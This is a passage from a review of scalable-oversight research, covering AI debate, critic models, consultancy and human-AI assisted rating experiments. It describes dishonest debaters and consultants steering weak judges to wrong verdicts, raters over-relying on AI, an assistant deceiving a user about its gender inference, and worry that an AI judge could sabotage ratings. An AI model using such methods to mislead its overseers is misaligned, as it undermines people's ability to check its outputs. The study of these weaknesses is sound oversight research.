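In every pair, the critic and the judge came from the same developer and usually from the same family of models. They may therefore overlook the same errors, which would make the critic less useful than an unrelated one. But related models may also find each other's arguments easier to follow. Elasky and colleagues thought shared blind spots were the more likely problem and planned to test critics from other families.

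Related research suggests that changing families may achieve less than one would hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge the same factual claims independently. If two models accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

chance that both accept it = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

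If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the share of false claims that both accept is 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 8.2%, while halving one model's error rate instead reduces it to 6.3%.

Gorbett and colleagues found those two average correlations, within and across families, using one method of reading the models' internal activity. With that method, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them. With another method, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Their models did not argue with or persuade one another, so a critic from another family might still raise objections that a related one would not. But a developer choosing a critic should probably consider its accuracy before its family.

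*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. A critic could therefore be much better than the judge on average and still miss many of the same errors.

### Critics that are free to agree

The same reader objected that a critic who may agree with the proposer is not an opponent, and that the protocol is closer to an elaborate grader than to debate. The reader argued that the adversarial setting is the one that matters for scalable oversight. Elasky and colleagues accept that their version is collaborative and plan to train models under both collaborative and adversarial rules. They chose the collaborative version to make the comparison with consultancy fair, since neither format forces a model to defend something it believes is false.

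Collaboration may produce better verdicts than debate when the models are honest. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, let two models look for the source of their disagreement and change their minds. On expert-level questions, weaker judges chose the right answer 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% of the time after a standard debate. However, the analysis assumes that the models reason in good faith and that the judge almost always accepts whatever they agree on. When the models usually reach agreement, the judge's own ability hardly matters, and the scheme comes close to RLAIF.

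They also prove that if consulting the models never makes the judge less accurate under any protocol of this type, and makes it more accurate under at least one, then the judge must be weaker than the better of the two models. Being weaker is necessary but not sufficient. All five judges in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues were weaker than their critics at solving the problems, and two of them gained nothing on code.

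### One criticism was enough

The later speeches did not measurably improve the successful pairs' verdicts on code and logic. Judges who saw only the critic's opening message agreed with judges who read the full debate in 94–99% of cases, and their macro-F1 was statistically indistinguishable. Adding a speaker on the proposer's side did not make up for the lack of a critic. When two consultants each defended their own solution to the programming problems, the Qwen3.5-35B judge did not improve significantly and Qwen3-4B's macro-F1 fell by 5.6 points.

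Rebuttals may have hurt the weakest pair. On code, they changed 104 of Qwen3-4B's verdicts from rejection to approval and 28 from approval to rejection, but its error rate barely changed. On maths, this judge scored 0.625 when it saw only the answer, 0.625 when it also saw the critic's opening message, and 0.575 when it read the full debate.

Dropping the rebuttals also removes most of the extra cost. With a solution already written, the larger Qwen pair cost about 1.6 cents per programming problem for answer-only judging, 2.1 cents with one criticism and 5.9 cents with a full debate. The single criticism raised the cost by about a third, while the full debate nearly quadrupled it and reached the same macro-F1 as the single criticism. This comparison covers only labelling with untrained debaters, so rebuttals could still be useful during training.

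## What the judge lacks and what the judge can check

A critic can be more accurate than the judge for two reasons. The judge may lack information, as when a question is about a story that only the critic has read. Or the judge may have all the necessary information but lack the skill to solve the problem. Either could give the critic the same advantage, but help that works in one case may not work in the other. Most early experiments on debate between language models withheld information from the judge, although people will probably fall behind future AI systems in skill too.

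### What a quotation can repair

Suppose a judge who has not read a story must decide whether its captain knew his ship was carrying explosives. The judge can only guess. One debater then quotes a line in which the captain signs for the cargo, and software confirms that the line appears in the text. The judge now has the missing fact and can understand it as well as the debater. The line could still mislead, perhaps because the captain signed without looking, but the other debater has also read the story and can quote the passage that shows this.

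Now suppose the judge has the full text of a physics problem and two solutions that reach different answers. Quoting the problem doesn't help because the judge has already read it. The judge needs to know whether the fourth step of a solution follows from the third, and can't find that out by searching the text. A debater can sometimes split the step into pieces that the judge can follow, just as showing a slow judge the factors of 8,051 lets it reject the claim that the number is prime. Other steps require years of study to understand, and every piece would need further explanation.

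A quotation from a hidden text gives the judge new information in Shannon's sense, while an argument about a text the judge can already see can help only by making the existing information usable. This seems easier for a single mistake than for a whole solution. In training runs by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, convincing the judge of the right solution appeared much harder for debaters to learn than pointing out errors.

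Debaters can easily fill gaps in the judge's information only if the judge can trust what they supply. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), models debated questions about images before a judge who could not see them. The judge had to rely on the debaters' descriptions, which can be invented in a way that verified quotations cannot. The paper warns that an eloquent model could use an invented description to lead the judge to a false conclusion.

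### Debates about hidden stories

Much of the early evidence comes from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate these questions in one or two turns, and neither format made judges significantly more accurate.

Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with longer debates and skilled debaters, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. The judges chose between two answers about a science-fiction story that was hidden from them and typically about 28,000 characters long. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The software highlighted genuine quotations so the judge could tell them from paraphrase.

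Judges who could only have guessed at the start were right 84% of the time after debates, compared with 74% after consultancy. The researchers estimated that faulty and ambiguous questions capped accuracy at about 92.5%. The average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story, so the debaters had done most of the searching for relevant lines.

The amount of quoted text does not fully explain the result. Human consultants quoted more new text per round than human debaters did (402 characters against 362), but their judges were less accurate. In about half of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence. When GPT-4 debated, it quoted only 127 new characters per round and often repeated itself, and judges were no more accurate with debate than with consultancy (78% against 80%).

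In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also hid the passage from the judge, but they optimised the language models' arguments to be persuasive. Human judges were 60% accurate without help and 88% accurate after a debate between the most persuasive models. For model judges, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%.

These are large gains, but a rater in plain RLHF would normally be able to read the document. The unaided judges in these experiments did badly because the researchers withheld the document from them. Michael and colleagues caution that they tested only this limited kind of gap and that the result may not hold for differences in reasoning.

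### When the judge sees everything

In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues studied both kinds of gap with nine sets of two-choice questions. In three sets, the debaters could read an article and the judge saw only the extracts they chose, which software verified. In five other sets, on subjects such as maths, logic and graduate-level science, everyone saw the same text. The ninth set used images that everyone could see. Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, the weakest, to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered directly, without the article.

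| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Same text for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Debate helped three of the four judges when the article was hidden, but only one when everyone had the same text. On the image questions, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate made no clear difference. Even on the hidden-article questions, every judge did better when given the article than when following a debate about it. A developer who can give raters the relevant document should do that first, and consider debate when the material is too long to read.

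More persuasive debaters also led to more accurate verdicts when the article was hidden, but made little difference on the other text questions. The researchers suggest that judges depend more on debaters when they cannot get the information elsewhere. Khan and colleagues had likewise found that debate brought no gain over direct answers in a few tests without a hidden text, though they only tested the same model as debater and judge. Elasky and colleagues infer from this earlier work that some of debate's advantage came from finding evidence rather than better checking.

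When the models could choose which answer to defend, judges in consultancy found a wrong choice about as convincing as a right one. Judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices when an opponent argued the other side, although they also rejected more right ones. The opponent therefore helped judges notice errors, even where overall accuracy did not improve.

The 2024 results may understate how much debate can help a judge who lacks skill. The researchers did not train the debaters to debate or the judges to judge, and they suspect that ordinary training prepares models better for answering questions directly. Asking the judges to reason step by step before the verdict either made no difference or lowered their accuracy, perhaps because they relied on their own weaker reasoning instead of the debaters'. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the newer judges that benefited from criticism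 could also see the whole problem, and they checked the criticism themselves. Criticism can therefore help a judge who sees the whole problem, as long as the judge can follow the objection.

A similar test with people would need judges who can see a problem but cannot solve it. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt in which researchers asked people with no programming experience which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, and had language models argue for the answers. The researchers dropped the design after two pilots, mainly because models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were too bad at arguing for wrong answers to easy questions.

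### People and models judging science debates

In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compared people and models as judges of debates about ten little-known developments in science and technology, including mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each of whom had three turns of up to 100 words. The debaters knew far more about the topics than the non-expert judges, though they had no text hidden from the judges. No software checked the debaters' facts. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement before and after the debate.

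People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The rise is statistically significant, but it looks more impressive than it is because the debate group happened to start well below 50%, even though the researchers had balanced the groups so that about half the people began with a false belief about the topic. If everyone in the debate group had ignored their first answer and guessed at random, accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. The percentages imply group sizes of 92 for debate and 80 for consultancy. With so few people, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, and the nine-point difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance.

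Some ways of selecting or combining people's verdicts gave better results. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, people who reported at least 85% confidence after the debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone, but only 28% of verdicts were that confident. Group votes went from 43% accurate before the debate to 63% after it, or from 46% to 65% when confident members' votes counted for more. Discussing the debate with one another did not improve people's results.

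The results for model judges were mixed:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma-3-4B's loss were statistically significant. Different starting accuracy partly explains the contrast between people and models, because the first five models already answered most questions correctly and had little room to improve. It does not explain Gemma-3-4B's loss, because that model had the most room to improve and ended up no better than chance. Two other small open models also became less accurate, though not significantly.

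To remove the models' head start, the researchers ran further tests that instructed each judge to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. When the assigned belief was false, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. These figures are hard to compare with the human ones because a model that keeps its assigned belief may be following instructions rather than finding the argument unconvincing.

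### Letting the models settle their disagreement

In all these experiments, the debaters argued in ordinary prose and did not have to identify the exact point on which they disagreed. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies this style of debate. The collaborative method of Jiang and colleagues does direct the models to the crux of their disagreement.

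They tested it on 620 expert-level questions on which two models gave different answers and exactly one was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, had all the information the models had but were much weaker. The table gives their average accuracy for the two pairs of models.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
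| Standard debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two independent opinions | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Resolving the disagreement | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always copying the better model | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Nearly all of the apparent 30-point gain in judges' accuracy from standard debate comes from narrowing the choice. An unaided judge had to pick from every option in the question, while a judge choosing after a debate had only two candidates, one of them right, and would have scored 50% by guessing. The debates did not help these judges tell which model to believe. Reading two independent opinions worked better than debate in eight of the 12 combinations of questions, models and judge.

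Resolving the disagreement worked better still on average, but the judge hardly took part. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the two models ended up agreeing on 607 questions, and the judge adopted their answer on 605 of them. Because one model always started with the right answer, most of the remaining mistakes must have happened when that model abandoned it. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed on the wrong answer so often that the judges scored only about 38%. With two independent opinions, they scored about 57% on the same questions.

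Overall, a developer would have done slightly better by finding out which model was more accurate and copying it than by resolving the disagreement, though resolving the disagreement worked better for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2.

### When fact-checks mislead the judge

Letting the judge check facts to make up for missing information can backfire, as a small experiment in 2026 showed. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-length descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them, each with a right and a wrong answer. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which both had the description, debated each question three times. The judge had only the transcript. Before the verdict, it could put a limited number of claims to an oracle, another copy of the model that had the description and replied "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

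| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

With two checks, the dishonest side won 7.5 percentage points more often with either judge. In about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes, the oracle had rejected a claim by the honest debater that was true or close to it. One judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention whether anyone disputed it, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no".

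The smaller judge had a different problem. In about 80% of its new mistakes, it checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, then sided with that debater because the claim was confirmed. A better oracle would not fix this, because the judge still has to identify which facts matter. An opponent could have pointed out that the fact was irrelevant, but the checks came after the debate ended.

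The perfect score with 20 checks comes from only 39 debates, too few to distinguish it from the 1.9% error rate without checks. The experiment also didn't test the judge on the two answers without a debate, so the larger judge's 98% accuracy without checks may be partly due to wrong answers that were easy to recognise.

### Does help pay only within a range of ability?

Results like these suggest that assistance helps only judges who are able enough to check it but not so able that they don't need it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses a curve of a similar shape to describe how well a judge performs, not how much assistance adds. It treats oversight as a contest between models and assumes that a model's skill at the contest stays flat at first as its general ability rises, then climbs, then levels off.

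The evidence for the lower limit is stronger. Gemma 7B gained nothing from debate in 2024 even when it could not see the article, Gemma-3-4B's performance fell to chance in 2026, and the weak judges used by Jiang and colleagues could not tell which debater was right. However, Elasky and colleagues' results for Gemini 3 Flash showed that a judge needs to be able to follow an objection, even if it cannot solve the problem itself.

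The lower limit also depends on the form of the help. A judge who cannot check anything can still gain by copying a more accurate critic, although the scheme is then only RLAIF. In a debate between two assigned answers, there is no single verdict to copy, so the same judge can only guess which side to believe. Jiang and colleagues ranked three judges by unaided accuracy. The weakest did 6.3 points better when the models had to seek agreement than when they debated, probably for this reason, but the other two did about three points better with debate.

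The upper limit seems to apply only when the judge lacks skill. Gemini Pro 1.5 was exactly as capable as the debaters it judged, and debate still helped it when it could not see the article. Debate made it less accurate when it and the debaters saw the same text. Even with the same text, an equally capable model can sometimes help. The larger Qwen model that Elasky and colleagues tested gained about five points from criticism by a copy of itself.

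The idea that assistance helps judges of middling ability most remains a conjecture. The closest thing to direct evidence is the same-text experiment by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, where GPT-3.5 gained accuracy while the weakest and strongest judges lost it. But even if debate made no difference to any of the four judges, there would be about a 14% chance of at least one p-value as low as GPT-3.5's. Gemini Pro 1.0, a judge of roughly the same ability as GPT-3.5, showed no clear gain. The 2026 science debates don't show a clear middle range either, since GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started at almost the same accuracy, but one improved and the other got worse.

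A proper test would vary the judge's ability in small steps while keeping the problems and the critic the same, but none of these studies did that. Training could also move the limits. In the training runs by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, extra rounds of debate helped a deliberately weakened judge more than the standard one. It is also unclear whether human judges are above or below the threshold for debate to work, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls for experiments to find out.

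## What experiments with human evaluators show

Experiments with people can test whether human judges are able to use the help that current AI systems offer. Assisted people produce better labels than plain RLHF if they judge more accurately than unaided people, and better labels than RLAIF if they also judge more accurately than the AI that helps them. A scheme that meets only the first condition is hard to justify on accuracy, but a developer might still use it out of concern that an AI judge could sabotage the ratings.

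The table sorts the main accuracy results by these thresholds. The most recent and by far the largest experiment is in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). None of these experiments involved training a model on the resulting labels.

| Study | Task and help | Unaided people | AI alone | Assisted people | Beats unaided people? | Beats AI alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
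| Bowman and colleagues | Exam questions, chat model | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% | Yes | Yes |
| Bowman and colleagues | Questions on long stories, chat model | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% | Yes | Yes |
| *Human-AI Complementarity* | The AI's 280 least certain fact-checks, web evidence | 67.3% | 60.5% | 73.3% | Yes | Yes |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | – | 70.1% | Yes | Unclear |
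| Shi and colleagues | Safety tasks, suggested answers | 62.5% | 65.3% | 61.7% | No | No |
| Shi and colleagues | Safety tasks, subtasks | 62.5% | 63.4% | 64.5% | Slightly | Slightly |

The fact-checking row covers only sentences the AI was unsure about. On the full set of 1,918 sentences, people scored below the AI's 87.7% with every form of help.

### People with a chat model in 2022

In the oldest and clearest success, Bowman and colleagues let people question a chat model with 52 billion parameters however they liked. One group answered questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. The other answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words and had five minutes for each, too little time to read the story. On both tasks, assisted people were about ten percentage points more accurate than the best result from the model alone. A vote among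 four assisted people, weighted by their confidence, scored higher still, at 78.0% on the exams and 86.0% on the stories.

People and the model had different strengths. The model recalled facts well but was unreliable at arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Participants learned to ask it for facts and definitions first and for help with the whole question later, because hearing a wrong answer early could sway them. They also asked about each answer option separately, clearing the conversation each time to expose contradictions. For the stories, they asked for quotations and checked them against the text.

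These habits did not prevent confident mistakes. When the four participants' combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, it was right 81% of the time on the exams and 88% on the stories. The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and only four people per task after the researchers left out the best performer in each group. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which real evaluators would not, but their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average from the first half of the work to the second. Models have since become much better at reasoning, so people may now add less.

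### CriticGPT and invented bugs

OpenAI tested assistance on the kind of data it used to train ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out problems in code. Contractors added subtle bugs to programs ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of each altered program, and the researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT by RLHF. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it.

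Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code alone. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and partly to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of some bugs.

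CriticGPT's critiques also included problems that did not exist or hardly mattered. In one example, a program meant to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir" checked whether the file's path began with those characters. The critique correctly identified that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. It also listed as a problem that the program opened files only for reading, which is a minor point at most. In general, longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false or trivial ones.

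Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer invented problems and trivial complaints. Contractors working alone made the fewest of these. *Human-AI Complementarity* describes the result as a failure to exceed the AI's own performance, which is fair if performance means the number of bugs caught. But the human–AI team achieved a better trade-off between real and invented problems than CriticGPT alone did at any setting. Whether this trade-off matters more than the number of bugs caught depends on how much harm false alarms do in training, and McAleese and colleagues did not know the best balance.

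The experiment closest to an RLHF comparison had a negative result. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a hard programming problem, only one of which passed all the tests, and they could not run the code. Critiques did not significantly improve their choices, so assistance failed the first threshold. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a working solution to each problem, but the critic had only one attempt at each critique and often could not identify what was wrong with the failed solution. Assistance can therefore help people list faults in ordinary code without helping them choose between answers to hard problems.

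CriticGPT had more success with answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. People reviewed its objections to such answers, and in 24% of these reviews they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly low rating 6% of the time. Part of this difference may come from selection, because the assisted reviewers saw only answers that CriticGPT had objected to.

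### Fact-checkers who see the evidence or the verdict

People and AI can also divide the work without helping each other. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, the Google DeepMind researchers had their AI fact-checker judge each sentence 50 times and measured its confidence by how much its valid verdicts agreed. They kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used a majority vote of human raters for the other 280 sentences. On those sentences, unaided people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The combination was 89.3% accurate on the full set, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Because the researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, the gain might be smaller on new ones.

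When the human raters also saw web evidence that the AI had collected, the combined accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Practice may explain much of this further gain, because the 89.3% came from the first round, while the assisted raters could include anyone from the earlier rounds. When the researchers later ran both conditions over the same period with experienced raters, the combined accuracy was 90.3% without the evidence and 90.5% with it.

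A separate set of ten experiments, run side by side, showed that the evidence did help less experienced raters. Each group saw a different selection from the AI's output. The table compares individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences with that of unaided raters.

| What raters saw | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
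| Search results and selected quotations | Better (71.3% → 79.3%) | No clear change (61.5% → 64.0%) |
| The AI's verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better (86%) | Worse |
| All of these plus confidence | Better (84%) | Worse |
| Two analyses with opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

The displays in the "worse" rows caused over-reliance, which means that raters followed the AI into mistakes they would have avoided alone. A bare verdict did not do so measurably, but raters who saw one still did somewhat worse when the AI was wrong, so it may not be safe either. Quotations were the only form of help that made raters more accurate where the AI was right and did no harm where it was wrong. (The paper also gives the unaided accuracy in this round as 69.3%, but the breakdown in the table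 matches the 67.3% used here.)

Paying raters for accuracy did not stop them from over-relying on the AI. In a further experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. With this bonus, unaided raters were 67.1% accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong, up from 61.4%. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on these sentences than unaided raters offered the same bonus, so lack of effort probably does not fully explain over-reliance.

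### Judges with strong prior beliefs

People may also resist help that contradicts what they already believe. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested this with 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged a factual claim, for example about how well cloth masks work, and then discussed it over three rounds with either two opposed GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o consultant. Both the debaters and the consultant had reference sources on the claim. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions.

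Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with a gain of about seven points in both the sceptical and mainstream groups. With a consultant, who argued for the wrong side about half the time, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The sceptical group improved by five points with consultancy, while the mainstream group lost more than seven. People with mainstream views gave up a correct verdict in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debates. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* summarises a later version of the study, which added claims about climate change and found debate 4 to 10 points ahead of consultancy.

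The break-even formula shows that consultancy looks worse here than a real adviser would. Based on the published breakdown, judges were right in about 84% of sessions where the consultant argued for the truth and 37% of those where it did not. Judges were right 61.4% of the time unaided, so a consultant would have helped if it was right more than about 52% of the time. A consultant who was right 70% of the time would have matched the debate. This assumes that judges would have responded to it in the same way, but an adviser free to choose its side might make mostly plausible mistakes.

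Debate passed the first threshold in this experiment, but there was no control group that simply thought again or read the sources. It is less clear that the human judges added anything. When GPT-4o judged the debates instead, it was 69.8% accurate, about the same as the human judges. Its accuracy was 78.5% when it was told to imitate a participant's background and beliefs and the debaters also knew about that persona. A developer who wanted accurate labels on these claims could have had GPT-4o judge the debates instead of people.

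### A test on 3,957 safety tasks

Shi and colleagues tested assistance on a much wider range of tasks. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets. In some items, people decided whether an AI assistant had been deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Others tested factual knowledge, reasoning or the ability to predict which of two replies a user had preferred. At least three people judged each item under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human verdict.

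One group saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short argument. The answers appeared in random order and without the model's confidence, to discourage people from defaulting to its top answer. Another group worked with Gemini 3 Flash, which divided each task into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

Both methods build on *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which tried similar help on 191 items where the AI was unsure. Shi and colleagues report that subtasks failed completely at detecting deception in that work. The subtasks showed raters what a conversation was about, but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. In the new experiment, the model therefore also had to explain why each subtask mattered.

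Neither form of help changed overall accuracy much, but both changed which items people got right:

| | Suggested answers (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Items the AI got right, c | 65.3% | 63.4% |
| People's accuracy where the AI was right | 76% → 84% | 78% → 89% |
| People's accuracy where the AI was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| People's overall accuracy | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
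| Break-even value of c | 67% | 60% |

With Sonnet's suggestions, people answered correctly on about 190 more of the items Sonnet got right and about 220 fewer of the items it got wrong. Sonnet's accuracy was just below its break-even point, so its suggestions slightly lowered people's overall accuracy. Gemini's was slightly above its break-even point, and its suggestions raised people's accuracy by two percentage points.

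Assisted people made more of the same mistakes as the AI, which matters for training but doesn't show in the overall figures. On detailed but unsafe plans for the household robot, for example, people correctly refused 89.7% without help, 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with subtasks. A method that leaves overall accuracy unchanged can still make human ratings a much weaker check on an AI judge.

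Seeing the right answer among Sonnet's suggestions often did not help people choose it. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, people who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception task and 16% of the time when predicting a user's preferred reply. Each task had two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right about half the time. In one deception item, an assistant assumed in an answer that the user was male, then told the user it had no information about their gender. All three unaided people recognised the deception. Two of the three who saw Sonnet's suggestions did not, although one suggestion pointed out the contradiction.

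Subtasks could mislead people even when the AI had the right answer. One question asked for a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other people. Gemini had the right name, but people saw only its three subtasks. Each subtask started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in and led to a different wrong director.

### Which tasks gained and which lost

The results varied widely between tasks. The next table covers the 3,163 items the researchers kept for testing and shows six of the eight datasets.

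| Task | Unaided people | With suggested answers | With subtasks | Sonnet alone | Gemini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to treat groups differently | 37.9% | 69.0% | 72.4% | 84.5% | 72.4% |
| Facts that require a web search | 80.4% | 53.3% | 76.7% | 81.2% | 89.2% |
| Deceptive messages | 46.9% | 42.0% | 48.0% | 46.6% | 42.6% |
| Cultural knowledge | 71.0% | 71.6% | 72.8% | 72.8% | 67.0% |
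| Household robot plans | 84.7% | 82.6% | 84.1% | 78.3% | 83.6% |
| A user's preferred reply | 46.1% | 50.2% | 44.7% | 53.4% | 48.8% |
| All eight datasets | 64.6% | 63.3% | 66.5% | 67.0% | 64.9% |

AI help raised people's accuracy by more than 30 points on the first task. The task used laws and medical sources to test when groups should be treated differently, and few people would know these rules. But the two AI systems were at least as accurate on their own as people were with AI help, so the gain passed only the first threshold.

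A simpler explanation than over-reliance for the heavy loss on web-search questions is that the models could not search the web while assisting people. They could search when the researchers measured their accuracy on these questions and on cultural knowledge, so people received advice from a much less informed system than the one scored in the "AI alone" columns. The web-search dataset accounts for all of the overall loss from suggested answers. On the other seven datasets combined, suggested answers raised people's accuracy by about one point.

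The same difference affects the best result. People who worked with subtasks beat Gemini alone by a statistically significant 1.6 points on the test items, but by only about half a point on the six datasets where neither version of Gemini used search. Sonnet alone was also slightly more accurate than people with Gemini's help, so a developer with access to both models would have gained no accuracy from the human raters.

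### Choosing between the person and the AI

Unaided people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3%, so a perfect selector, which always picked the correct verdict when either the person or Sonnet had it, would reach 78.0%. With suggested answers, people corrected Sonnet on only about 7% of items, which lowers the perfect selector's accuracy to about 72%.

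These ceilings overstate what people know because they also count lucky guesses. When predicting a user's preferred reply, Sonnet was right 53.4% of the time. A perfect selector, which chooses the right answer whenever either Sonnet or a person gave it, would reach 70.4%. Replacing people's answers with coin tosses would raise that to 76.7%, since a coin would be right on half of Sonnet's mistakes. No real system could pick out the lucky guesses without already knowing the answers.

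Some differences between people and AI follow a pattern. On one group of household tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. But Sonnet also correctly accepted 15 safe instructions that people refused, and people correctly accepted only one that Sonnet refused. People were partly more cautious, so a developer might get some of the same benefit by telling Sonnet to refuse more often. The comparison with Gemini is better evidence of a real human advantage. People caught 20 unsafe instructions that Gemini missed, while Gemini caught eight that people missed, and there was almost no difference on the safe ones.

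Shi and colleagues tried many rules for choosing between a person's verdict and an AI's, based mainly on how confident each was. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and type of human help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, average accuracy was 0.3 points below that of the better source alone. Across the whole test set, combining Sonnet with unaided people gained at most about one point over Sonnet alone. Another approach used a language model to read each question and decide whether a person or an AI should answer it, but on average this did no better than the AI alone.

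Confidence is a poor measure of accuracy when the AI makes the same mistake every time. On 39 unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong verdict all five times while people gave the right one, so a rule based on agreement among Sonnet's answers kept the wrong verdict. The rules missed about 59% of the available human corrections on the three datasets about safety and deception, but only 3–4% on the other five. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the AI's confidence tracked its accuracy fairly well on a single kind of task, which may be why a similar use of confidence worked there.

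The comparison between assisted and unaided people is also observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of randomly assigning people to them. Some groups were very small. Only 11 unaided people judged the household tasks, so a few careful or careless raters could affect the result. Because each form of help came from a different model, it is impossible to tell whether the method or the model caused a difference.

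Data handling also distorted an early version of the analysis, which discarded 25.8% of unaided ratings on cultural knowledge because people had formatted their answers differently, but almost none of the ratings made with subtasks. This error produced most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on that dataset until the researchers corrected it. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell with both forms of help, and the fall is large enough that these problems probably do not explain all of it. The small differences in overall accuracy are much less reliable.

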